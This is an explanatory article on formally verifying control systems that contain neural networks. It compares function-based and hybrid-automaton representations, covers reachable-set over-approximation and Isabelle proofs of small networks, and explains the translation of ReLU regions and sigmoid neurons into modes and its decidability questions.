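# Function-based and automaton-based representations in the verification of systems with neural networks

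## The control loop and the two ways to represent the network

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that computes commands for a machine from measurements of its state. Engineers have built such controllers for drones, cars and legged robots, some of which can injure people when they fail. Verification means proving that a system has a stated property for every starting state in some set, whereas testing covers only the runs someone tried. A proof needs a mathematical description of both the network and the machine it controls. The function-based representation writes the network as a composition of functions, one per layer, that maps an input vector to an output vector. The automaton-based representation makes the network part of a hybrid automaton, a model that combines finitely many modes with differential equations. The choice of representation partly determines what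 a tool can prove about the whole system and how long the guarantee holds. Throughout, "network" means a trained feedforward network, in which data passes through the layers in one direction and the weights are fixed.

### A sampled control loop

The plant is the machine being controlled. A vector $x$ describes its state (positions, speeds, angles), and a differential equation $\dot x = g(x,u)$ describes how the state changes under a command $u$, which the network supplies. The plant and the network form a closed loop because each command changes the state, and the network uses the new state to compute the next command.

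Digital controllers work in steps. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, known as sample-and-hold. Every $T$ seconds, a sampler measures the plant's state, the network computes a command from that sample, and a component called a zero-order hold keeps the command constant until the next one replaces it. The plant keeps moving between samples, but the command does not respond to that movement until the next sample.

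A cart from a yearly comparison of verification tools makes a good small example. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe it among twelve benchmark systems. A spring connects the cart to a wall, and a weight on a rotating arm inside the cart serves to steady it. The state has four numbers, which obey

$$\dot x_1 = x_2,\qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 + 0.1\sin x_3,\qquad \dot x_3 = x_4,\qquad \dot x_4 = u.$$

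One of the benchmark's networks sets $u$ once per second, so a run of 20 seconds contains twenty commands.

Small differences in the loop give different systems, and a guarantee for one carries over to another only with a further argument. Clavière and colleagues allow for computing time, so the command from one sample takes effect at the next sampling instant. In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022), the new command applies at once. One of the four tools in the 2026 comparison, immrax, treats the network as acting continuously, without sample-and-hold. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) considers one network at different sampling frequencies, up to the limit of an infinite frequency. Some researchers replace the differential equation with a formula for the next state. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande,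 Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use $x + (F(x) + B\,u(x) + \epsilon)\,\delta$, where $F$ describes the plant's own motion, the matrix $B$ describes how the command enters, $\delta$ is the step length and $\epsilon$ is a bounded disturbance. A proof about that formula covers the states at the steps, but not what a continuous plant does between them.

### The network as a function

A network with $L$ layers is the composition

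$$f = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1, \qquad f_i(x) = a(W_i x + b_i).$$

The input goes into $f_1$, the result into $f_2$, and so on. Each layer has a matrix of weights $W_i$ and a vector of offsets $b_i$. The activation function $a$ acts on each entry of the vector separately, and without it the whole composition would collapse into a single matrix multiplication plus an offset. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, list the most common choices:

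$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max\{0,z\},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \tanh(z)=\frac{e^{z}-e^{-z}}{e^{z}+e^{-z}}.$$

The graph of ReLU (rectified linear unit) consists of two straight pieces. The sigmoid $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The last layer usually has no activation.

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate their method on a network small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, two sigmoid neurons and one output:

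$$u = 3\,\sigma(0.3x_1+0.2x_2+0.1) + 5\,\sigma(0.1x_1+0.5x_2+0.2).$$

Suppose $x_1$ lies between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. All the weights are positive and $\sigma$ is increasing, so the output is smallest at $(2,1)$ and largest at $(3,2)$. It therefore runs from about 5.69 to about 6.49. Two evaluations have settled a question about infinitely many inputs. (Real networks mix positive and negative weights, and then this shortcut fails.)

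The formula contains neither time nor memory, so the same input always gives the same output. The function $f$ does not describe how the plant responds to the command.

### The hybrid automaton

Time and switching come in with the hybrid automaton. Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, defines it as a graph together with a finite set of real-valued variables. The vertices of the graph are modes and the edges are switches between modes. Besides the initial values, a hybrid automaton needs:

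- a flow for each mode, usually a differential equation, which governs how the variables change in that mode;
- an invariant condition for each mode, which must hold for the system to remain there;
- a guard for each switch, which must hold for the switch to happen;
- a reset for each switch, which fixes the values of the variables just after it.

Henzinger folds guard and reset into a single "jump condition", while Ivanov and colleagues keep them apart.

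Henzinger's first example is a thermostat with one variable, the temperature $x$, and two modes. In mode Off the temperature falls according to $\dot x = -0.1x$, and in mode On it rises according to $\dot x = 5 - 0.1x$. The system starts in Off at 20 degrees. The guard $x<19$ allows the heater to go on, and the invariant condition $x \ge 18$ forces it on by the time the temperature reaches 18 degrees. In mode On the guard for switching off is $x>21$ and the invariant condition is $x \le 22$.

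Solving the equation for Off gives $x(t)=20e^{-0.1t}$, so the heater first turns on between $t \approx 0.51$ and $t \approx 1.05$. The automaton does not specify exactly when, so a proof about it has to cover every time in that range. The thermostat needs no real reset because switching the heater does not change the temperature. Henzinger's model of a train on a circular track does need one, because the train approaches the same gate again after passing it. When the train is 100 metres past the gate, its distance to the gate is reset to a value between 1,900 and 4,900 metres.

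The word "invariant" also has a second meaning. The invariant condition described above belongs to a single mode, and the system leaves the mode before the condition fails. An invariant of the whole system is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. For the thermostat, the temperatures from 18 to 22 degrees form such a set.

### Two meanings of "automaton-based"

Researchers combine neural networks with hybrid automata in two ways. Ivanov and colleagues translate a sigmoid network into modes and differential equations, which they then combine with the automaton of the plant. The other way is to keep the network as a function that the model evaluates at one place, while the automaton describes the plant and perhaps some surrounding logic. Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, regard hybrid automata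 as the dominant approach for systems with AI components. They describe models that capture robot, surroundings and software together "with each ANN in a single state" (ANN stands for artificial neural network).

The cart with sample-and-hold control can be modeled as a hybrid automaton in which the called network is an ordinary function inside a reset. The automaton's variables are the cart's four variables, the command $u$ and a clock $t$. It has one mode, with the cart's equations plus $\dot u = 0$ and $\dot t = 1$ as its flow and $t \le 1$ as its invariant. One switch leads from the mode back to itself, with the guard $t = 1$ and the reset $t := 0$, $u := f(x) - 10$ (the benchmark shifts the network's output by 10). The automaton is complete once it is given an initial command.

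A network translated into an automaton can still match the function exactly. Ivanov and colleagues build their automaton from the layer formula and prove that the outputs it can reach are exactly the values of $f$. The function-based and automaton-based representations are therefore not strictly exclusive, and it is more useful to state which parts of a system are functions and which are automata than to label the whole system. Some models of a whole system contain no hybrid automaton. Attala and colleagues themselves, for example, include the network in a model of the control software as communicating processes.

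Translating the network into an automaton lets an existing tool for hybrid automata analyse the network and the plant with the same method. Keeping the network as a function $f$ requires a separate method for bounding the outputs of $f$, but a specialised network verifier can do this.

### Properties of the network and properties of the system

A component-level property concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. Ivanov and colleagues write it as an implication: if the input $y$ satisfies a condition $\xi$, then the output $u=f(y)$ satisfies a condition $\psi$. The range from 5.69 to 6.49 above is an example. A system-level property concerns the behaviour of the closed loop or of the whole control software. For the closed loop, the implication is that if the initial state satisfies $\xi$, then the state $x(t)$ satisfies $\psi$ at every time $t \ge 0$.

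Whether an output of 6 is dangerous depends on the plant, so the small network's range alone can't show whether the system is safe. In conventional aircraft development, engineers break a safety requirement down into a full specification for each part. Clavière and colleagues argue that this mostly fails for a network, because its expected behaviour is a set of examples, which leaves the inputs between the examples unspecified. They therefore verify the system as a whole. Similarly, Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock say in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* that some properties of software may depend on all its components at once.

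The most common kind of system-level property is safety, which requires the system to stay out of a set of bad states over some length of time, called the horizon. The cart with the one-second network has a bounded horizon: each of its four state variables must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds, from any starting state in a small box. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) treats a case where a bounded horizon would be awkward. A network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, and the concentration in the blood must stay below a toxic level however many doses follow.

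Reaching a goal has a different logical form. For two other networks, the same cart has to enter a given region of positions and velocities within 5 seconds. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, define both requirements over $T$ steps. Let $I$ be the initial states, $A$ the unsafe states, $G$ the goal, and $X_t(S)$ the set of states that the system can be in at step $t$ after starting in $S$. Then

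$$\text{avoid:}\quad \forall t \le T:\ X_t(I)\cap A=\emptyset, \qquad\quad \text{reach:}\quad \forall x\in I\ \exists t\le T:\ X_t(\{x\})\subseteq G.$$

The system may reach the goal at different steps from different starting states, and the definition does not require it to stay there afterwards.

Other properties concern software more than motion. Attala and colleagues (2025) use a modelling language that captures the order and availability of events, for instance whether the software can issue a command before it has received the sensor readings, or whether it can always accept the next reading. They also compare a network with the conventional controller it replaces, using a relation called conformance, which requires the network to behave like the controller except that chosen output values may differ by at most some $\varepsilon$.

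Clavière and colleagues quote the aeronautics requirement that a catastrophic failure must have a probability below $10^{-9}$ per hour of flight. Proofs about sets of states do not produce such probabilities. They establish that no state in the model leads to a failure, which is a stronger result within the model, but they do not cover failures that the model omits, such as a broken sensor.

### Reachable sets and over-approximation

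The reachable set contains all states that the system can enter from a given set of starting states. If it contains no bad state, the system is safe. Tools can rarely compute this set exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, which contains the whole reachable set and perhaps other states. If the over-approximation contains no bad state, the system is safe.

For a sampled loop, the tool computes the reachable states one period at a time. It starts from a set $X_0$ of states and finds a set $Y$ that contains every output of the network on $X_0$. It then computes all states that the plant can enter within one period, starting anywhere in $X_0$ under any constant command from $Y$. The set of states reachable at the end of the period becomes the new $X_0$.

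A toy system shows where the excess comes from. The plant moves from $x$ to $x+u$ in each step, and the controller is the single layer $u=-x/2$. Every step halves the state, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 approaches 0. The procedure bounds the commands between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds any such command to any state between −1 and 1, which gives values from −1.5 to 1.5. This range allows for the state 1 together with the command 0.5, a pair that never occurs. The bound grows by half in every step, reaching 2.25 after two steps and more than 57 after ten, when the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

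If states beyond 2 are unsafe, the proof fails at the second step, although the system never comes near 2. A failed proof therefore doesn't show whether the system is unsafe or the computed set was just too large. Showing that a system is unsafe requires an actual run that violates the property. Clavière and colleagues point out that searching for such runs can prove a system unsafe but never safe. Tools often combine this search with an attempted proof. In the 2026 comparison, the tool CORA first simulated random runs. If one violated the specification, CORA checked that run again with sets, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors. Otherwise it attempted the proof.

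One way to reduce the excess is to keep track of which command belongs to which state. According to Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, tools that analyse the network and plant jointly can do this but have trouble with large networks, while tools that analyse them separately can handle larger networks but have to pass information between different kinds of set. Another way is to split the starting set. In the toy system, states from 0 to 1 get commands from −0.5 to 0, which leads to values from −0.5 to 1. States from −1 to 0 lead to values from −1 to 0.5. Together the two halves give a range of −1 to 1, while the unsplit set gave −1.5 to 1.5.

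A verifier can also compute backward from a target, and the target then determines whether the approximation may include too many states or too few. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues over-approximate the states that may lead to an unsafe set, since missing one could hide a danger. For a goal, they under-approximate the states that must lead there, because including a state that misses the goal would make the proof wrong.

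### Guarantees without an end

The split tightened the bound and also showed that one step from the interval between −1 and 1 leads back into that interval. Every later step therefore does too, so the interval is an invariant and the toy system is safe for ever. Following the sets forward for more steps would not have proved this. Sirman and colleagues observe more generally that approximation errors compound from step to step in tools that propagate reachable sets through the loop, so these tools cannot give guarantees over an unbounded horizon.

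Sirman and colleagues base their own proof about vancomycin on an invariant. Let $c$ be the current concentration, $C_{\text{safe}}$ the toxic boundary and $f(c)$ the dose that the network chooses (its other inputs, such as age and weight, stay constant for the proof). For every $c \le C_{\text{safe}}$, the sum of $c$ and the peak rise from the dose $f(c)$ must be at most $C_{\text{safe}}$. This sum can only overestimate the new peak, because it ignores how much of the old drug the body eliminates before the new dose peaks. For a given patient, the peak rise is a constant times the dose, so the condition is linear in the network's output and a network verifier can check it. They do the rest of the proof in Rocq, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, using induction on the number of doses to show that the concentration stays below the boundary, provided that each dose has time to peak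 before the next. A property of the network alone that the proof about the rest of the system assumes, like this one, is called a network contract.

### No algorithm for every hybrid automaton

Better tools will not remove the need for approximation entirely, because exact reachability for general hybrid automata is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer every instance of the problem correctly. Reachability is decidable for timed automata, in which every variable is a clock that advances at rate 1. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) shows that adding one stopwatch, a variable that can also stand still, makes it undecidable. The proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can still carry out any computation. An algorithm for reachability would also decide whether such a machine ever halts, which no algorithm can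 do.

They also found a class that remains decidable, the initialized rectangular automata. In each mode of such an automaton, the rate of change of every variable lies in a fixed interval, and a variable whose interval changes at a switch must get a new value there. Even the thermostat falls outside this class, because the temperature's rate of change depends on the temperature itself, and the temperature keeps its value when the heater switches. Yet a proof that the temperature never reaches 23 degrees takes only a few lines. A particular automaton can still have a proof even though no method works for every automaton, and most work on networks in control loops consists of finding systems and properties for which a proof is possible.

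### Four questions for every case

Such proofs are hard to compare until one knows what exactly each of them covers. The same four questions help in every case.

1. What does the model contain? This includes which part is a function and which an automaton, and whether time is continuous or comes in steps.
2. Which property does the proof establish, and does it concern the network alone or the whole system?
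3. Over what horizon does it hold? Twenty seconds of a cart's motion and an unlimited series of doses call for different kinds of argument.
4. With what error? There may be excess in a computed set, a gap between the equations and the physical plant, or a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that the property itself allows. Excess in an over-approximation can only make a proof fail, while a gap between equations and plant can leave a correct proof about the wrong system.

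## A network proved on its own as a composition of functions

A proof about a network alone needs only the function $f$. In an early result, *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* (Brucker and Stell, 2023) showed that a proof assistant can check such proofs for trained networks. The proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, accepts a user's proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Formal verification usually starts from source code or a written specification, and a trained network has neither in a form that people can read. Brucker and Stell therefore import the weights from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, as definitions that Isabelle can prove theorems about. Their example network classifies digits on a dot-matrix display.

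### Two encodings in Isabelle

The formalization has since grown. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) presents it as an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online library of Isabelle proofs. The entry has two encodings of a feedforward network.

The older textbook representation of a neural network is a graph. In *Theory NN_Digraph* in the Archive of Formal Proofs, each neuron has an activation function, a bias and an identifying number, and each edge has a weight, a source and a target. No edge may lead from a neuron to itself, at most one edge may lead from one neuron to another, and every edge must go from a lower-numbered neuron to a higher-numbered one. Data therefore never returns to a neuron it has already passed, which makes it easier to prove that the computation ends.

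The other encoding follows TensorFlow closely and represents a network as a list of layers. In *Theory NN_Layers* in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a dense layer holds weights, biases and an activation function, while an activation layer only applies a function. The list of layers is the composition $f_L\circ\dots\circ f_1$ in another notation. One version of the encoding uses lists, which run faster and which Brucker and Stell recommend for proofs about a particular network. The other uses matrices, which suit general theorems about all networks.

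*Theory NN_Layers_Main* in the Archive of Formal Proofs contains a proof that converting a well-formed layer-based network from lists to matrices and back returns the original network. Brucker and Stell also report a proof that the list and matrix versions compute the same outputs. They describe graphs and layers as equivalent too, for networks that both can represent. A plain list of layers cannot represent a graph with an edge that skips a layer. *Theory NN_Digraph_Layers*, the file in the Archive of Formal Proofs that connects graphs and layers, builds layers out of edges and proves that they have the right pattern of connections, but it has no theorem that the predictions agree.

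### What they proved, and about how large a network

One of the two example networks in the entry classifies four-pixel images as showing a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line. Each pixel has a value from 0 (white) to 1 (black). The network has three outputs and 16 hidden neurons, which use a step function that returns 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise.

*Theory Grid_Layers_List* in the Archive of Formal Proofs reduces this whole network to an explicit formula. After division by two, everything depends on one number,

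$$s = x_3 + 2x_2 + 4x_1 + 8x_0.$$

The network reports a line in one direction if $2.5 < s \le 3.5$ or $11.5 < s \le 12.5$, a line in the other direction if $4.5 < s \le 5.5$ or $9.5 < s \le 10.5$, and no line otherwise. The formula in effect treats the pixels as the digits of a binary number, where the four possible lines are 3, 12, 5 and 10, and few trained networks have such a readable description.

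Two of the theorems cover infinitely many inputs. One states that for any four real numbers, exactly one of the three outputs is 1, so the answer is never ambiguous. The other states that each of the four lines keeps its class under slight noise, with tolerances per pixel between 0.04 and 0.1. The formula shows why the tolerance can't be much larger. If the two black pixels of line 3 lie between 0.96 and 1 and the two white ones between 0 and 0.04, then $s$ lies between 2.88 and 3.48, just inside the range. If the black pixels are exactly 1 and $x_0$ alone rises to 0.07, which a person would hardly notice, then $s = 3.56$ and the network reports no line.

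A third theorem states that the network in Isabelle agrees with TensorFlow's predictions to within a millionth, but only on a finite list of test images. This leaves a small gap, because the other theorems are about exact real numbers while TensorFlow uses rounded ones, and their agreement on all other inputs is only inferred from the tests.

The second example, a "compass" network in *Theory Compass_Digraph* in the Archive of Formal Proofs, has nine inputs, layers of three and four neurons, four outputs and 43 edges. The theory's theorems establish that the automatic import gives the same network as a hand-typed encoding, and that the predictions match TensorFlow's within 0.0001 on four inputs. None of the network's neurons has a nonlinear activation function, so the network reduces to one matrix multiplication plus an offset. These networks are very small, and the work is valuable more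 for how little one has to trust than for its scale.

Later work generalizes the method. Stell (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning for High-Assurance Systems*, adds interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, and proves that network computations are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a constant times the change in the input. Her thesis provides an exact formula where one is manageable, interval bounds where it is not, and a combination that subdivides the input range until the bounds are tight enough. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) contains an Isabelle proof of the universal approximation theorem, that sufficiently large sigmoid networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem guarantees that a good network exists but does not show whether a particular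 trained network is good.

### From layers to regions

The exact formula for the line network was possible because each hidden neuron has only two behaviours. A ReLU neuron also has two, since it either outputs 0 or passes its input through. When the set of neurons that pass their input through is fixed, the network only multiplies by matrices and adds vectors. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise affine, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and on each region the output is $A_i x + b_i$ for some matrix $A_i$ and vector $b_i$.

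García Soto and Prabhakar (2025), in *A Compositional Algorithm for Computing a Switched System Representation*, compute these regions and formulas. For a single layer, their algorithm starts with the whole input space as one region and the formula $Wx+b$. It then processes the neurons one at a time. Each neuron's input is zero on a flat surface, which cuts existing regions in two. The algorithm replaces that neuron's row of the formula with zeros on the negative side and leaves it unchanged on the positive side. It discards empty pieces immediately, so they cause no further splits.

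To join two layers, the algorithm takes each region $P$ of the first, with formula $Ax+b$, and each region $Q$ of the second, with formula $Cy+d$. The combined region and formula are

$$R=\{x\in P : Ax+b\in Q\},\qquad x\mapsto CAx+Cb+d.$$

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is small enough to do by hand:

$$u=\tfrac12-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

The first neuron cuts the line at −1 and the second cuts it at 1, which makes three regions. The fourth combination of on and off can't occur, because $x$ would have to be above 1 for the second neuron to be on and below −1 for the first to be off.

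| Region | First neuron | Second neuron | Output $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x\le -1$ | $0$ | $0$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| $-1\le x\le 1$ | $x+1$ | $0$ | $-\tfrac{x}{2}$ |
| $x\ge 1$ | $x+1$ | $x-1$ | $-\tfrac12$ |

In the middle region, this is the controller $u=-x/2$ from the previous section's toy system. Outside that region, the magnitude of the command stays at half a unit.

Interval arithmetic is much looser on the same network, for the same reason as in the toy system. For $x$ between 1 and 3, the region's formula gives exactly $u = -\tfrac12$, but the separate ranges of the two neurons, 2 to 4 and 0 to 2, only bound $u$ between −1.5 and 0.5. Splitting the input at 2, as in Stell's refinement, narrows the bounds to −1 and 0.

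### How the number of regions grows

With one input, each neuron in a layer adds at most one cut, so a single layer of $n$ neurons has at most $n+1$ regions. Composition can make the number grow far faster. Take the two-neuron layer

$$t(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12).$$

As its input goes from 0 to 1, the output of a two-neuron layer can rise from 0 to 1 and then fall back to 0, which gives two linear pieces. Each piece covers the full range from 0 to 1, so feeding the output into another copy of the layer splits each piece in two and gives four. Ten copies in sequence have 20 neurons and 1,024 pieces, while 20 neurons in a single layer would give at most 21.

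In general $n$ neurons allow at most $2^n$ combinations of on and off. García Soto and Prabhakar ran their algorithm on randomly generated networks and found far fewer regions than this bound allows:

| Layers | Upper bound on regions | Regions found | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2^{5}$ | 8 | 0.004 |
| 3 | $2^{11}$ | 13 | 0.04 |
| 4 | $2^{20}$ | 205 | 12.3 |
| 5 | $2^{23}$ | 10 | 0.5 |
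| 5 | $2^{25}$ | 6,519 | 18.2 |
| 5 | $2^{28}$ | 12,787 | 138 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of its number of regions. Of the three networks with five layers, one has 10 regions and another has 12,787. Joining layers takes nearly all the time. In the largest case, finding the regions of the individual layers took about 0.02 of the 138 seconds. The weights were random, so the counts may not hold for trained controllers. A network with a bound of $2^{28}$ is also still small.

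The order in which the algorithm joins layers affects the amount of work but not the result. With four layers, it can join the first two and the last two in parallel and then join the results. If retraining changes only the last layer, this order requires two new joins, while working backward from the last layer one layer at a time requires three. The difference is larger in deep networks, because with pairwise joining the number of new joins grows with the logarithm of the number of layers. To answer a single question about a network, a solver such as Marabou can split cases only where necessary instead of listing every region.

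### Regions as modes

Suppose the plant is linear and moves in steps, $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k$, and the network's formula on region $P_i$ is $C_i x+d_i$. Substituting one into the other gives

$$x_{k+1}=(A+BC_i)\,x_k+Bd_i\qquad\text{when } x_k\in P_i.$$

The result is a switched affine system in which the network is no longer a separate object. This system is closely related to a hybrid automaton. Each region is a mode, and a formula for the next state replaces the differential equation. If the two-neuron network controls the toy plant $x\mapsto x+u$, the formulas for the three modes are $x+\tfrac12$, $\tfrac{x}{2}$ and $x-\tfrac12$.

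For a continuous plant with sample-and-hold control, the reset $u:=f(x)$ instead becomes one switch per region, with membership of the region as its guard and the affine formula as its reset. Both translations are exact, but 12,787 regions become 12,787 modes or switches. Both also depend on ReLU. The sigmoid curve has no straight pieces, so Ivanov and colleagues needed another way to turn sigmoid networks into automata.

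García Soto and Prabhakar use the translation to prove stability, which here means that the state returns to zero from any starting point. Their example has two state variables, two commands and a network with two hidden and two output neurons. It yields eight regions with six different formulas. Every resulting matrix has a norm below 1, so each step shortens the state vector, whatever the order of the modes.

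The example is easy, however, because the plant would return to zero without any controller. In three of the regions the network outputs zero, so the matrix there is the plant's own $A$, which has a norm of about 0.82. The norm test can also fail for a stable system. In the outer modes of the toy system, two nearby states stay equally far apart, so the test fails, even though a state that starts at 3 moves through 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 and then halves at every step.

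### Where the function alone is not enough

The function $f$ contains no plant, time or memory, so theorems about it can only relate an input to an output or compare the outputs for two inputs. They cannot express that a car avoids a collision, or that the command changes by at most 0.1 between samples. García Soto and Prabhakar had to add the matrices $A$ and $B$ before they could study stability.

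The behaviour of a system with the two-neuron network can depend heavily on the plant. If the motor is connected the wrong way round, the plant moves from $x$ to $x-u$. The network still has the same three regions and formulas, and its command still never exceeds half a unit. But a state of 0.1 now grows by 50% at every step until it passes 1, and from then on it increases by half a unit per step.

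## Verisig: the network rewritten as a hybrid automaton

Ivanov and colleagues built their tool Verisig for sigmoid and tanh networks, which have no affine regions to turn into modes. Their translation gives every neuron a differential equation instead.

Ivanov and colleagues rewrote the network as a hybrid automaton because tools for hybrid automata already handled nonlinear plants. The existing tools for networks described each ReLU by linear constraints, one set per linear piece, and passed these to a solver. In their 2018 preprint, they argued that piecewise linear constraints cannot capture a nonlinear plant, so these tools could prove nothing about most closed loops. Linear discrete-time plants were an exception. One could also replace the plant with a ReLU network, but a property proved for the replacement might not hold for the actual plant.

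### A sigmoid as a differential equation

The slope of the sigmoid depends only on the sigmoid's own value:

$$\sigma'(z)=\frac{e^{-z}}{(1+e^{-z})^2}=\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z)).$$

This resembles the differential equation of a plant, except that the variable $z$ is the neuron's weighted input (weights times inputs, plus offset) and not time. Ivanov and colleagues therefore add an artificial time $t$, which scales the input from zero up to its full value. For a fixed $z$, let $g(t)=\sigma(tz)$. By the chain rule,

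$$\dot g = z\,g\,(1-g),\qquad g(0)=\tfrac12,\qquad g(1)=\sigma(z).$$

Integrating this equation from $g=1/2$ over one unit of artificial time gives the neuron's output. The intermediate values don't represent anything in the network. For tanh, the corresponding equation is $\dot g=z(1-g^2)$, starting from $g=0$.

For a weighted input of 2, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.881$. The differential equation is $\dot g=2g(1-g)$, and it is easiest to solve through the ratio $g/(1-g)$, which grows exponentially at rate 2. The ratio starts at 1 and reaches $e^2\approx 7.389$ after one unit of time, so $g\approx 7.389/8.389\approx 0.881$. At half a unit, $g\approx 0.731$.

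If the weighted input can be anything from 1 to 3, evaluating the sigmoid at the two endpoints gives the exact output range, 0.731 to 0.953, because the sigmoid is increasing. In the differential equation, $z$ becomes a variable with an uncertain starting value and a derivative of 0. All the solutions start at one half, spread apart, and fill the same range at $t=1$.

The two descriptions agree exactly, but a tool for hybrid automata has to enclose every possible trajectory, and one big step of interval arithmetic gives a loose enclosure. If $g$ lies between 0.5 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds the rate $z\,g\,(1-g)$ between 0 and $3\cdot 1\cdot 0.5=1.5$. After one unit of time, the bounds on $g$ are then 0.5 and 2, although no sigmoid ever reaches 1. Tools get much better bounds by using many short steps and more flexible sets than intervals, but they take longer.

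### One mode for each layer

The automaton for a whole network has two variables per neuron. The variable $z_j$ holds the weighted input of neuron $j$, and $s_j$ follows the sigmoid. Each hidden layer is a mode with the flow

$$\dot s_j=z_j\,s_j\,(1-s_j),\qquad \dot z_j=0,\qquad \dot t=1,$$

and the invariant condition $t\le 1$. The guard $t=1$ ends the mode just when every $s_j$ has reached its neuron's output. The jump to the next hidden layer then applies that layer's weights and offsets and restarts the clock:

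$$z:=Ws+b,\qquad s_j:=\tfrac12,\qquad t:=0.$$

An extra mode at the beginning, which takes no time, holds the network's inputs. The last jump computes the command $u$ from the final values of $s$. (The published definition has two slips, a weight index that is off by one and a missing clock reset in the last jump, but neither affects the idea.)

The small network from the first section, $u=3\,\sigma(0.3x_1+0.2x_2+0.1)+5\,\sigma(0.1x_1+0.5x_2+0.2)$, becomes an automaton with three modes. For the input $(3,2)$, the first jump sets $z$ to $(1.4,\,1.5)$ and both $s_1$ and $s_2$ to 0.5. After one unit of artificial time, $s$ is $(0.802,\,0.818)$. The last jump sets $u$ to $3\cdot 0.802+5\cdot 0.818\approx 6.49$, the same value the formula gives.

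A network with $L$ layers of $N$ neurons needs $L+1$ modes and $2N$ variables, plus $t$ and $u$. Each extra layer adds a mode but no variables, because all layers use the same ones. A sigmoid network with five layers has six modes, whereas a random five-layer ReLU network had 12,787 regions in the translation by regions. However, the flow in these modes is nonlinear and may have hundreds of variables.

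### Composition with the plant

In the composed automaton, the plant runs in its own modes until the next sampling time. A jump then copies the measurements into the network's first mode. While the network's modes are active, every plant variable and the clock for physical time have rate 0. The network's last jump sets the new command and returns to the plant's modes. For a controller with three hidden layers that issues one command per second, a run of 20 seconds contains 60 units of artificial time.

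Freezing the plant while the network runs assumes that the network computes its command instantly. In the journal version, *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) note that a model that included computing time would also need a zero-order hold on the network's output. No part of the composed system is now represented as a separate function.

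### What an algorithm can decide

An exact translation does not guarantee that an algorithm can answer every question about the result. Such an algorithm exists for ReLU networks with linear conditions on inputs and outputs. Sigmoids are more difficult because they contain the exponential function. Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides every statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities, including statements with "for all" and "there exists", but no such procedure is known for statements that also contain the exponential function.

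For networks with one hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues remove the exponential by a change of variables. In the small network above, set $v_1=e^{-x_1/10}$ and $v_2=e^{-x_2/10}$. The two neurons become

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1}\,v_1^3v_2^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2}\,v_1v_2^5}.$$

Only polynomials and constants remain, so Tarski's procedure applies if the constants are rational. Here they are not. The numbers $e^{-0.1}$ and $e^{-0.2}$ are irrational, and so are the new limits on $v_1$ and $v_2$. Slightly wider input intervals fix the limits and do no harm, since a proof for more inputs covers the original ones. The offsets need a small change too, for instance from 0.1 to $\ln 1.105\approx 0.0998$, and strictly speaking the proof is then about a neighbouring network. (The final version of the theorem asks for "rational parameters", which taken literally allows no first-layer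 offset except zero, because $e^b$ is irrational for every other rational $b$. The preprint asks only for rational weights in the first layer.)

This trick fails when there is a second hidden layer, because its exponents contain the sigmoids of the first. Ivanov and colleagues show that questions about deeper networks with rational parameters can still be written using polynomials and exponentials, so an algorithm for answering them exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true.

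This conjecture from the 1960s concerns $n$ complex numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that a sum of rational multiples of them is zero only when all the coefficients are zero. It states that at least $n$ of the $2n$ numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n,e^{a_1},\dots,e^{a_n}$ are not linked by any polynomial equation with rational coefficients. The conjecture matters for decision procedures because it rules out unexpected equalities between expressions with exponentials. A decision procedure must recognise when two such expressions are exactly equal, and computing more digits can refute an equality but never confirm it.

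Schanuel's conjecture appears to still be open. Berarducci and Gallinaro assume it in a new proof that the real numbers with exponentiation are decidable, in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026). *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still describes that decidability as a conjecture.

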